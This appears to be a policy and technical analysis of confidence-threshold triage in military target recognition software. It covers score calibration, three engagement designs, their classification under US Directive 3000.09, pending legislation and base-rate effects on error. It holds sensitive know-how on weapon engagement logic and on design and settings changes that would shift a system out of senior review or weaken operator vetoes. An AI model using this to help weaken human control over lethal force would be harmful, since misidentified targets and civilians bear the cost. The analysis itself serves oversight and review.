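# Confidence-Threshold Triage in Military Target Recognition and the Requirement for Human Judgment over Force

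## Target recognition, confidence scores and who decides to use force

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds objects in sensor data and assigns them to classes such as tank, truck or aircraft type. It reports a confidence score between 0 and 1 with each identification. Confidence-threshold triage is one proposed way to divide the work between the software and the weapon system's operator. The software decides the cases with very high or very low scores, and only the doubtful ones in between go to the operator. Existing and proposed rules for weapons with autonomous functions call for human judgment or control over the use of force, and people disagree about whether human judgment over only the doubtful cases is enough.

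### From sensor data to a named object

Schachter's textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes a basic ATR system with two stages. A detector searches an image from a sensor, such as an infrared camera, radar or sonar, for anything that stands out from its surroundings, and passes a list of candidates to a classifier. The classifier rejects clutter, such as a hot patch of ground or an opening between two trees, and assigns a category to each remaining candidate.

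Engineers commonly describe targets at four levels of increasing detail: detection (something is there), classification (it is a tracked vehicle), recognition (it is a tank) and identification (it is a T-72). These words have no fixed meaning across programs, so claims about "identification accuracy" should be read with care. Schachter gives the example of a program to tell friend from foe among people on foot, in which a person counted as identified once the software had established that they were carrying a large weapon and not lumber or a farm tool. In another of Schachter's examples, a system that screens people entering a base, identification could mean putting a name to a face. Even the most detailed label may not show whose side an object is on, since a T-72 can belong to an enemy or to a NATO army.

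Aided target recognition uses the same technology but keeps a person in the decision. The machine is meant to reduce the operator's workload, and Schachter thinks most ATR systems are aided in a broad sense. The algorithms can be identical, typically producing a location, a category and some probability estimates, but in an aided system this output goes to a display and a person decides what to do about it.

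The operator and the software generally receive the sensor data by different paths. In Schachter's example, the software processes 14-bit imagery at 120 frames a second, while the operator watches annotated 8-bit video at 30 frames a second. The operator therefore checks the software's result using different evidence. This could help, since a person may notice things the software has no category for, or it could hurt, since the operator's picture is poorer.

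### Where the score comes from

Suppose the classifier labels an object a tank with a score of 0.8. That score usually comes from a list of probability estimates, one for each class in the software's catalog. If the catalog has three classes, the list might be 0.80 for tank, 0.15 for truck and 0.05 for armored personnel carrier. The estimates add up to 1, and some systems report only the largest.

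No catalog covers everything on a battlefield. If a catalog has three entries and none of them is "other", the system will still assign a combine harvester three confidence scores that add up to 1, and one of them may well be high.

The estimates also rest on an assumption about how common each class is. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a class given an image is proportional to how well the image fits the class, multiplied by how common the class was to begin with:

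P(class | image) ∝ P(image | class) × P(class)

Designers often set the last factor equal for all classes, as Schachter notes, so that tank, truck and personnel carrier each start at one third. If the system is placed beside a road where trucks are ten times as common as tanks or personnel carriers, the weights for the same image become 0.80 for tank, 1.50 for truck and 0.05 for personnel carrier. Rescaling these weights to add up to 1 lowers the estimate for tank to 0.34 and raises the one for truck to 0.64. A system that still assumed equal shares would go on reporting a tank at 0.8.

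Schachter considers it colloquial to call this number "confidence". In the stricter sense, confidence describes how far off an estimate may be, for instance an 80 percent probability that the true value lies between 0.7 and 0.9. A target report that gives only a score of 0.8 does not include such a range. Only testing can show whether the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match outcomes, so that nine in ten of the cases scored 0.9 are right.

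### Sorting ten detections

Muric and Minton (2026) state the triage rule clearly in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, though they had civilian uses in mind, namely fraud detection, medical triage and content moderation. They set two cutoffs, here called the lower and upper deferral thresholds. On its own, the machine accepts cases that score at or above the upper threshold and rejects those that score below the lower one. Cases between the two, in the referral band, go to a person.

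Take ten detections, each with a score for "tank", and thresholds at 0.20 and 0.90.

| Score | Detections | Who settles them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or higher | 0.98, 0.96, 0.93, 0.91 | The machine: tank |
| From 0.20 up to 0.90 | 0.81, 0.64, 0.47, 0.28 | The operator |
| Below 0.20 | 0.12, 0.04 | The machine: not a tank |

If the scores are calibrated, we can calculate the expected number of errors from them. Each detection the machine accepts has a chance of being wrong equal to 1 minus its score, so the top four contribute 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.07 + 0.09 = 0.22 false identifications, or about one for every four or five batches like this. The bottom two contribute 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16 missed tanks. The two figures are not interchangeable, because a missed tank may go on to do harm, while a false identification at the top can lead to a false engagement, meaning force used against something wrongly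 identified as a target.

Muric and Minton assume that the human reviewer never errs, so every false positive in their model comes from the top band, where no person reviews the cases and could catch the error. Real operators make mistakes, so some false engagements would also come from the referral band.

Machine learning researchers have studied this division of labor for years. In selective classification, a program pairs a predictor with a rule for when to abstain. Learning to defer extends this by jointly training the predictor and the rule for when to hand a case to a person.

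### Three ways to treat the confident cases

Settling a case in content moderation means leaving a post up or taking it down, but in a weapon system it could mean several things, and the whole assessment depends on which. Every version of the design sends the four doubtful detections in the example to the operator for careful review, but the versions differ in how they handle the four detections with the highest confidence scores.

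In variant A the machine engages them by itself. The operator has no part in those engagements beyond having switched the system on.

In variant B, the machine alerts the operator before it engages, then engages unless the operator vetoes in time. An operator who is busy with something else or has not understood the alert in effect allows the engagement.

In variant C, the system engages a target only if the operator approves, but the operator gives high-confidence cases just a quick check. The score now determines how much attention the human decision gets, rather than replacing it. The concern becomes whether looking for a second or two at a box marked "tank, 0.96" counts as a decision.

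In the wider literature, a weapon that needs a person's consent to engage has a "human in the loop", and one that a person supervises and can stop has a "human on the loop". Variant C puts a human in the loop, while variant B puts a human on the loop for the top band. The same hardware can often run in either mode. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, but according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, the operator must still make the final decision on whether to engage. Moving a system from variant C to variant B may therefore require only a change of settings or standing orders, and a reviewer who examines only the hardware will not know which variant is in use.

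### What the rules ask for, and why people disagree

Three bodies of rules and debate bear on whether a target-recognition system may send people only the doubtful cases. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". At the United Nations, states have debated lethal autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but according to Just Security they had not agreed even on a definition as of July 2026. The law of armed conflict, which binds every party to a war whatever weapons it uses, requires those who plan and decide on attacks to distinguish military targets from civilians and to call off attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive.

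A military would want the answer to be yes because it has few operators and little time. Anduril describes its drones as teams under the command of a single person, and one person cannot study every detection from every aircraft. *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a 2026 NOTUS news report, says the AI model Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign in Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Claude is a general-purpose language model, not target recognition software, but the figure illustrates the operational tempo, the rate at which a force has to find, decide on and engage targets.

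There is also a reasonable mathematical argument for triage. If a score p is calibrated and the alternative to a human check is a cutoff of 0.5, a perfect check prevents, on average, a number of errors equal to the smaller of p and 1 − p. Checking the detection at 0.47 prevents 0.47 of an error, while checking the one at 0.98 prevents 0.02. An operator with time to check only one would therefore prevent over twenty times as many errors, on average, by choosing the doubtful one. In Muric and Minton's software, which matches records that refer to the same thing, most scores are close to 0 or 1, so few cases need a person. If a weapon's classifier behaved the same way, a few operators could cover many detections.

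The argument assumes that high scores go with few errors and that the score measures the kind of errors that occur. Both assumptions are open to doubt. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009, about twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, the platoon's snipers reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized them to shoot. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

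Any sensible scoring system would have rated this a high-confidence case, the sort that triage would not send to a person. But a person did make the decision, with good information and long training, and got it wrong. The episode suggests that inputs can agree and still be wrong, but it does not show that an operator would have caught the mistake. Ramos accepts that software for fusing sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome, but opposes letting a machine make the lethal decision in close ground combat. Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work in open ocean, at high altitude or in structured airspace, where there is less clutter.

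Ramos's deeper objection is that a confidence score cannot replace judgment, because "AI computes; it does not judge." A child crouched by a roadside may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers try to work out which from context and behavior. Some errors also come from outside the image. NOTUS describes a mistaken US strike on a girls' school in Iran that had been labeled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. A classifier could match such a building perfectly to its catalog entry and report a high score, but the strike would still be a mistake.

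Speed is another reason for doubt, especially about variants B and C. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to secure control, because AI shortens the time in which anyone could intervene. If the operator has no time to use the veto, variant B is very close to variant A.

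This debate rests on a disagreement about what human judgment is for. If its purpose is to catch misidentifications, triage seems a sensible way to allocate scarce human attention, provided the scores are reliable. If a person is supposed to weigh each use of force, including whether this tank, next to that house, should be attacked at all, then a score of 0.98 for "tank" is no reason to leave the person out. The US wording does not clearly favor either view. According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment changes with the environment in which a weapon operates. A defender of triage can therefore argue that a quick check, or none, is appropriate for an easy case. Critics reply that the score only indicates which targets are easy to recognize, and that deciding whether to attack an easily recognized tank can still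 be hard.

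## Deciding whether the design counts as an autonomous weapon under US policy

A review under Directive 3000.09 begins by classifying the weapon. The class depends mainly on whether an operator or the weapon selects the targets, and it helps determine whether the weapon needs approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. Under the directive's current text, variants A and B are autonomous weapons and variant C is semi-autonomous. This reading is well supported for weapons that search for their own targets, but less certain for weapons that an operator sends after targets already chosen. Fairly small changes to a design can move it into another class.

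### Which version of the directive applies

The Department of Defense issued the latest known version of its directive on autonomous weapons on January 25, 2023, replacing one from November 2012. It may be updated again. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on June 5, 2026, giving the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and ordering annual reviews after that.

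The deadline fell on September 3. As of early December 2026 there were no news reports of a revised directive, so the 2023 text is still the one to use. The department could have signed a revision without publicity, though, so a reviewer should check its directives website before relying on the 2023 wording. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary on the yearly National Defense Authorization Act, note that the act for fiscal year 2024 requires the department to brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive.

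It is hard to predict how a revision would affect triage. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the memorandum aims to keep up with "rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems" and to ensure that the department's adoption of AI respects the chain of command. Neither aim clearly implies more or less human selection of targets. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS of a concern that the department would move too fast and take people out of the decision to kill. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less worried and trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons.

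### What it means to select a target

The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets ...". The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. The department calls an autonomous weapon system "operator-supervised" if operators can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, even when the weapon has failed.

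A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software can find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the weapon. But the operator must still decide which targets to engage.

Target selection is the "identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". Because of the words "for engagement", software that labels an object a T-72 has not yet selected it, even though an engineer would say the software has identified it. Selection happens only when a person or a machine chooses that T-72 as something to attack.

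A Defense Department official told NOTUS in June 2026 that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive does not contain that phrase. The official's claim may be true in the loose sense that someone always activates the weapon, but the directive covers weapons that, once activated, choose and attack targets with no further human input. A reviewer should therefore not accept "there is a human in the loop" as a classification.

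### Classifying the three variants

The classification depends on what happens to the four detections that the machine accepts as tanks in the earlier example.

| Variant | Treatment of the four confident detections | Class under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The machine engages them by itself | Autonomous | Yes, with a narrow exception for non-lethal force |
| B | The machine engages unless the operator vetoes | Operator-supervised autonomous, if the veto is usable | Yes, except in certain defensive roles |
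| C | The machine engages only if the operator approves | Semi-autonomous | No |

Variant A is the easy case, since no person has selected any of the four.

Variant B is an autonomous weapon even though operators can override it, because the definition includes weapons designed to allow an override. An operator who sees the alert and lets the engagement go ahead therefore doesn't count as having selected the target. Variant B counts as operator-supervised only if operators can stop an engagement in time. If alerts arrive faster than a person can read them, the system hardly meets that description, and it would lose the exemptions that depend on supervision.

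A weapon is autonomous under the directive if it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Both variants can do this for everything above the upper threshold, so they count as autonomous even though the operator decides the four doubtful cases. A design that referred 95 percent of its detections to a person and engaged the rest on its own would still be autonomous. The directive also requires senior review for weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, unless their intended use falls within an exemption.

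The lower threshold does not affect whether the design counts as an autonomous weapon. When the machine discards a detection with a confidence of 0.04, it may miss a real tank, but it uses no force.

Variant C fits the semi-autonomous definition because the software only proposes targets and the operator selects them. But the definition sets no minimum for how long the operator must look or what they must consider. Formally, a one-second glance at "tank, 0.96" followed by a button press counts as a selection. This weakness in the classification means that a finding of "semi-autonomous" cannot establish that the operator exercised any real judgment. The classification isn't meant to establish that, since the policy requires appropriate levels of human judgment for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

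The timeout default, which is what the system does if the operator does not decide a referred case in time, can change the answer for variant C. If the default is to hold fire, variant C stays semi-autonomous. If the default is to engage, the weapon can attack a target that nobody approved, which makes it effectively variant B. The same applies to doubtful detections in any of the variants.

An operator may select a specific target group as well as an individual target, so a single approval can lawfully cover a whole formation of enemy tanks while the weapon remains semi-autonomous. It should not cover four tanks scattered over a valley whose only connection is that each scored above 0.90.

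The directive covers only weapon systems, so a contractor might argue that it does not apply to target-finding software that sends a list of scored detections to a separate strike unit. CSIS wants to close that gap by treating the whole "kill chain", including the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets, as a weapon system. This would require a new definition of the term. Under the present definition, a reviewer should check whether someone in the strike unit still chooses what to attack, or whether the unit attacks everything on the list.

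### Approving a type of target in advance

The best argument against classing variants A and B as autonomous is that a person did select the targets, only earlier. Suppose a commander orders at 6 a.m. that the system may engage a particular model of tank whenever the confidence score is above 0.95, and at 9 a.m. the system finds one and attacks. On this view, the commander chose what to attack and how confident the system had to be, so it shouldn't matter that the choice came three hours before the tank appeared.

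Under the glossary in the Department of Defense directive, a specific target group must be a discrete group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft or a particular flotilla of vessels. A general class of targets does not qualify, and neither does a specific type, such as "a particular model of tank or aircraft". The commander's order nearly matches this last example.

Adding a confidence score to the order does not mean that a person has selected the target. "This model above 0.95" covers fewer objects than "this model", and "above 0.99" covers fewer still, but any number of unknown objects could fit each description. At six o'clock nobody knows whether the order covers no tanks or thirty, or what will be standing next to them. The machine later settles on a particular tank, which counts as selecting a target under the directive.

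Setting the target type, area, hours and threshold in the advance order is a human decision about force. A commander could offer it as evidence that the system allows appropriate human judgment, but it does not make an autonomous weapon semi-autonomous.

A weapon that an operator launches at targets already seen is harder to classify. The semi-autonomous class includes "fire and forget" munitions and munitions that lock on to a target after launch. Their operating procedures must make it as likely as possible that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets within its reach are ones an operator has selected. For example, an operator might watch a tank formation on a drone feed, select it, and fire a missile that uses ATR to pick out the tanks on arrival. The missile may accept a detection at 0.96 with no further human check, as in variant A, but the operator chose the formation before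 launch and the software is only finding it again.

A and B count as autonomous when the software's search finds the high-confidence targets, as it normally does in triage, because no operator has selected them. They may not count as autonomous if an operator picked out those same objects before the software scored them. This exception weakens as the flight gets longer and the search area larger, since other vehicles have more chance to enter the seeker's view. A developer who relies on it should be able to show how often something other than the selected formation is present when the seeker switches on.

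### What the senior review examines

A weapon classed as autonomous mostly faces more scrutiny from senior officials rather than a ban. When the Pentagon released the 2023 text, Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

The Department of Defense requires the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve the weapon before formal development. It requires a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and military planners supports these officials. Fielding means making the weapon, even a prototype, available for operational use, so a service cannot avoid the second review by calling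 a weapon experimental while using it in combat.

At the earlier review, the officials look largely at designs and plans. They verify that:

- the design gives commanders and operators the means to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment
- the weapon keeps its engagements within the limits its commanders and operators intend
- the design and the way the military means to use it take account of the risk to non-targets, including through "target selection and engagement logic"
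- the design addresses the chance and consequences of failure
- there are plans for realistic testing, including against enemy countermeasures, and for following the department's ethical principles for AI
- lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review.

The deferral thresholds are part of the logic for selecting and engaging targets, so officials should see them at this point. But the directive does not mention such thresholds, and a reviewer who does not ask for them might get only a general description of the software.

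By the fielding review, developers must have gone beyond plans and demonstrated that the interface, training and doctrine allow people to exercise appropriate judgment. Testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that programmers can correct unintended behavior quickly. Monitoring must also be in place to detect changes in the operating environment or data inputs that could cause failures. Moving a triage system to the truck-heavy road described earlier would be such a change. Lawyers must have completed a full legal review.

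Under the directive, minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not avoiding all risk by never firing. It gives no figure for what is acceptable. The under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but those would apply to the weapon's performance as a whole and would not determine whether a designer should set the upper deferral threshold at 0.90 or 0.99.

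Approval covers the weapon that officials reviewed. A later version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" enough to put it outside the earlier approval. People could disagree about whether lowering the upper threshold from 0.95 to 0.85 is a substantial change to the algorithm, since the classifier stays the same but the weapon now attacks many objects that it previously referred to a person. Officials can avoid this dispute by writing the permitted range of thresholds into the approval.

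A similar difficulty arises when the same hardware can run as variant B or variant C. The autonomous definition depends on what the weapon can do, while the semi-autonomous definition and its exemption depend on what the weapon's developers intend. If variant B is a supported setting, the weapon is not exempt, because the exemption excludes weapons with any mode intended to function autonomously. If the developers intended only variant C and a unit later turns on automatic engagement, the unit is at fault. Combatant commanders must make sure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon beyond the limits of its exemption without specific approval.

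### Who can skip the review

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", at the request of any of the four officials who take part in the two reviews. The waiver covers the review and its checklist, but not the separate rule that weapons must allow appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, so a developer cannot use it to excuse a design that gives people no real role in that judgment.

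Congress has made these waivers more visible. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify the defense committees of a waiver in writing within 30 days, including the reason for it, the weapon it covers and its expected duration. The notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. An earlier act requires yearly reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including those with waivers. The department need not send a new notice when a waiver runs past its expected end, which Basumallik and colleagues identify as a gap.

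The Department of Defense exempts four groups of weapons from senior review, so they need no waiver. The first is purely semi-autonomous weapons, which includes a genuine variant C. The second is autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel (equipment, not people). The other two are operator-supervised weapons that defend against materiel targets, and these exemptions matter most for variant B.

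One exemption covers weapons that protect bases, vehicles, ships and aircraft with people in them. The threat must be an attempted "time-critical or saturation" attack, meaning one that comes too fast or in too great numbers for ordinary handling, such as thirty drones attacking a ship. Militaries already field defenses of this kind. The other exemption covers the defense of deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles. Oddly, it doesn't require the attack to be time-critical, even though no crew is in danger.

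There are good reasons to exempt defensive systems from the extra review. A crew facing incoming missiles may die while an operator studies each one, the targets are machines, and the weapon is defending a known place. But the exemption removes the review where the operator has the least time to decide. Variant B would need senior approval to hunt tanks even if the operator had a minute to veto each attack, but it could defend a ship without that approval when the operator has two seconds.

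The exemption may also be harder to qualify for than it looks. It applies only to operator-supervised weapons, which must let operators end an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable. That ability is most doubtful during a saturation attack. If tests show that operators cannot use the veto in those conditions, the design's eligibility for the exemption would be in doubt, as well as the quality of oversight. Variant A does not qualify because it gives the operator no such role.

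A weapon exempt from senior review must still allow appropriate levels of human judgment, go through realistic testing and pass a legal review. Its interface must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. In a triage system, this should mean that operators can tell which detections the machine will settle without them.

The department's acquisition guidance must require a written determination that an exemption applies, before formal development and again before fielding. If variant B is exempt, that document may contain the only explanation of why supervision is real, so it is the first thing to request.

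### When the weapon must stop or ask

One clause of the directive could be read as supporting triage. Testing must give the Department of Defense sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe, a geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", consistent with what commanders and operators intend. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before continuing.

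Triage has much the same structure as this clause, in that the machine continues when conditions are met and otherwise drops the case or refers it to a person. But the clause requires a weapon to stop or ask a person if its target has left the permitted area or its time has run out, and does not mention a confidence score. The word "confidence" in the same passage refers to how sure the department can be after testing, not to how sure the software is about a particular object.

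A score cutoff could reasonably count as one of the "other" constraints. A commander who orders the weapon to engage only above 0.95 has limited how it operates, and a detection at 0.81 falls outside that limit. The checklist for the review before development uses a slightly broader phrase, "environmental and operational parameters", and a score cutoff is a parameter in the ordinary engineering sense.

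On the other hand, people can check the time and area of an engagement without relying on the software, whereas the score is the software's own estimate. Lawyers often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering things similar to those listed, and on that reading weather or altitude would fit better than a score. The clause also depends on the intentions of commanders and operators, so a cutoff that a contractor set at the factory and that no commander knows about would be unlikely to qualify.

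I think the text allows the broader reading but does not require it, and that reading would support only part of triage. It would support having the weapon stop or ask the operator when confidence is below the threshold. It would not show that the weapon may proceed without a person when confidence is above the threshold, because the clause restricts engagements and does not authorize them. For example, a tank identified with 0.98 confidence that has driven out of the permitted area is still off limits without new operator input.

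The broader reading would also prohibit the weapon from firing by default when the operator doesn't respond in time. If a doubtful score triggers the clause, the weapon has to obtain operator input before it continues, and silence is not input. A system that refers a detection at 0.64, waits ten seconds without a response and then fires would violate the clause. A developer who cites the clause in favor of triage would also have to accept this limit on the timeout default.

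### What Congress has proposed

The directive is department policy, so the department can rewrite it without an act of Congress. Provisions in the fiscal year 2027 defense authorization bill would put part of it into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the bill on June 10, 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a framework that keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

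The committee's text would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its use of force, and take manual control if it fails. The weapon would also have to keep records of its target selection data and logic. The bill would make the existing senior review a legal requirement and set criteria for testing. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that weapons work in realistic conditions against an adapting enemy, although the proposed budget would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

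The record-keeping rule could be especially useful for triage. If the records include scores and thresholds, investigators could tell whether a false engagement came from a detection the machine accepted alone or from one an operator approved. The supervision rule could be a serious obstacle to variant A, depending on its exact wording. The committee drew substantial parts of its text from the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which Senator Mark Kelly introduced on June 4. Kelly's bill requires supervision and a means of intervention only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". If the committee's rule has similar qualifications, a developer could argue that supervision is not appropriate for a weapon designed to work without it.

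Kelly's bill also requires the test office to certify certain weapons before fielding, but only those that can select and engage targets "without human supervision". That would cover variant A but probably not variant B. The bill's plan for an incident repository is stricter, because the military would have to report cases in which a system selected a target contrary to the commander's intent, even if it never fired. Vetoes in variant B and refusals in variant C could then show how often confident identifications are wrong, information that a triage system otherwise tends to lose. The committee's text also includes an incident repository that covers near misses.

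The House committee's version is lighter. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it gives the department a year to update its autonomous weapons policy and requires the update to include procedures for identifying who is responsible for authorizing, supervising and terminating the use of force. In variant A, the department would at least have to identify who is responsible for engagements that no operator approved. Basumallik and colleagues also note that the Senate version does not address the directive's waiver, so it is unclear whether waivers could still be used under the new legal standards.

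None of this was law by mid-November 2026. The House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). A Senate vote to move toward debate failed on July 14, with 50 in favor and 46 against (LegiScan, 2026, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). On November 17, Tiahrt was still urging Congress to pass the bill (2026, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*). Until it does, the department can act alone to change the definitions that make variant B an autonomous weapon.

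## Testing whether the confidence score tracks the chance of error

A triage system, whatever its class under the directive, protects people from the software's errors only if those errors get low scores. An operator studies a mistake scored at 0.64, but at most has a chance to veto or quickly check one scored at 0.97. A reviewer therefore has to find out how many errors get high scores, and whether that number would change when the system is used outside the test range. Published tests on radar and infrared images suggest that it often would.

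### Comparing scores with outcomes

The basic tool is a reliability table. Testers run the software on objects whose identity they know, sort the detections into bands by score, and compare the average score in each band with the share the software identified correctly. Here are invented results for 1,000 detections, using the score for the class the software chose.

| Score | Detections | Average score | Share right | Errors | Error rate in this band and all higher ones |
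|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 to 1.00 | 400 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 28 | 7.0% |
| 0.90 up to 0.98 | 300 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 42 | 10.0% |
| 0.70 up to 0.90 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 52 | 13.6% |
| 0.50 up to 0.70 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 42 | 16.4% |

With an upper threshold of 0.90, the machine would decide the 700 highest-scoring detections without an operator. Of those, 70 are wrong, compared with about 22 if the scores were calibrated. These 70 are 43 percent of all the errors, and they would remain even if the operator made no mistakes on the other 300 detections.

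Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the table into one number. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, give the usual formula:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of detections in band b, n is the total number of detections, acc_b is the share of detections in the band that are correct, and conf_b is their average score. For the table this comes to 0.4 × 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.06 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.062, so the scores are off by about six percentage points on average. Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any band, here 0.08.

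The last column of the table contains points on a curve that matters more for triage. For any cutoff t:

share kept(t) = detections scoring at least t / all detections

error rate(t) = errors scoring at least t / detections scoring at least t

Plotting the error rate against the share of cases the machine keeps shows how the rate falls as the machine keeps fewer cases. In a system well suited to triage, the error rate drops steeply toward zero. In the example, it drops from 16.4 percent when the machine keeps every case to 7 percent when it keeps the most confident 40 percent, which is still about one error in fourteen detections.

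A reviewer should ask for the whole table, because a low average error can hide a large error in one confidence band. Lee and Kim trained a standard neural network on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle, and measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.011. The maximum calibration error was 0.66. They treat the maximum with caution because a band with only a handful of detections can produce a huge gap between confidence and accuracy. Only the counts in each band would show whether that had happened.

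The direction of the gap between confidence and accuracy also matters, because scores that are too low waste the operator's time on easy cases, while scores that are too high let errors pass without the operator's review. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026), a study of land mapping from radar and optical images, plots accuracy minus confidence separately for cloudy and clear regions. It found that existing methods were overconfident under cloud, which an average over all weather would have obscured.

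### A calibrated score can still sort badly

Suppose the software gives every detection a score of 0.8 and is right 80 percent of the time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, yet the score contains no information about which detections are wrong. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well scores separate correct detections from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct detection scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

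It also matters what the score is supposed to measure confidence in. *Analyzing Errors in Controlled Turret System Given Target Location Input* (Karlson, Ban and colleagues, 2024) examined whether confidence scores predict how accurately a detector locates a target. The team, from the University of Pittsburgh and a US Army analysis center, trained a detector on 760 photographs of a drone, then compared the scores of 955 detections with the distance between the centers of the box the software drew and the true box.

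The correlation between confidence and location error was −0.29, where −1 would mean that error fell in a perfect straight line as confidence rose. Among the 712 detections scoring 0.99 or more, which triage would leave to the machine, the correlation was −0.07, so the score barely tracked the size of the location error.

Karlson and colleagues still conclude that confidence can help predict accuracy. They suspect that the correlation was weak because the data had too few low scores, and they found a stronger correlation, 0.61, between confidence and how far the predicted and true boxes overlapped. The test was fairly easy, since the detector was run on the same images it had learned from. The experiment also measured how accurately the detector located objects, not whether it identified them correctly, so it can't show whether misidentifications get low scores.

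Later work on location supports the same conclusion. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (Suttorp, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) describes a drone detector that combines thermal and ordinary video. Its uncertainty about whether a drone was present was fairly well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.057, but had an AUROC of only 0.626 for identifying frames in which the software had misplaced the drone. A separate estimate of uncertainty about position reached 0.739 on the same task. The researchers had expected the first measure to do worse because it estimates uncertainty about the drone's presence, not its position. A developer who offers one confidence score as evidence that the whole engagement will go as intended is likewise using an estimate of one kind of error to predict others.

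### When real targets become rarer

A score can lose its calibration even if the software, sensor and vehicles stay the same. On the truck-heavy road described earlier, a wrong assumption about the frequency of each vehicle type distorted the choice between them. The distortion can be much larger when real targets are rare.

Suppose testers run a system on 1,000 hostile vehicles and 1,000 others, and about 190 of the hostile vehicles and 10 of the others get a score of 0.95. The score is calibrated in this test, because 95 percent of the 200 vehicles that received it are hostile. A unit then takes the system to an area where only 1 vehicle in 50 is hostile. Among 5,000 vehicles there, 100 are hostile and 4,900 are not. If the same 19 percent of hostile vehicles and 1 percent of the others score 0.95, that score goes to 19 hostile vehicles and 49 others. Only 28 percent of the vehicles with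 that score are then hostile.

The general rule is easiest to write in odds:

real odds = odds implied by the score × (odds of a target in the field / odds of a target in the test)

In the example, the odds are 19 × (1/49) / (1/1) = 0.39 to 1, which is a probability of 0.28. Other scores shift as follows.

| Score, calibrated where 1 in 2 is hostile | Real chance where 1 in 10 is hostile | Real chance where 1 in 50 is hostile |
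|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

AUROC would not show this, because the scores rank hostile vehicles above others equally well in both places. The difference is in how many non-hostile vehicles could get a high score by accident.

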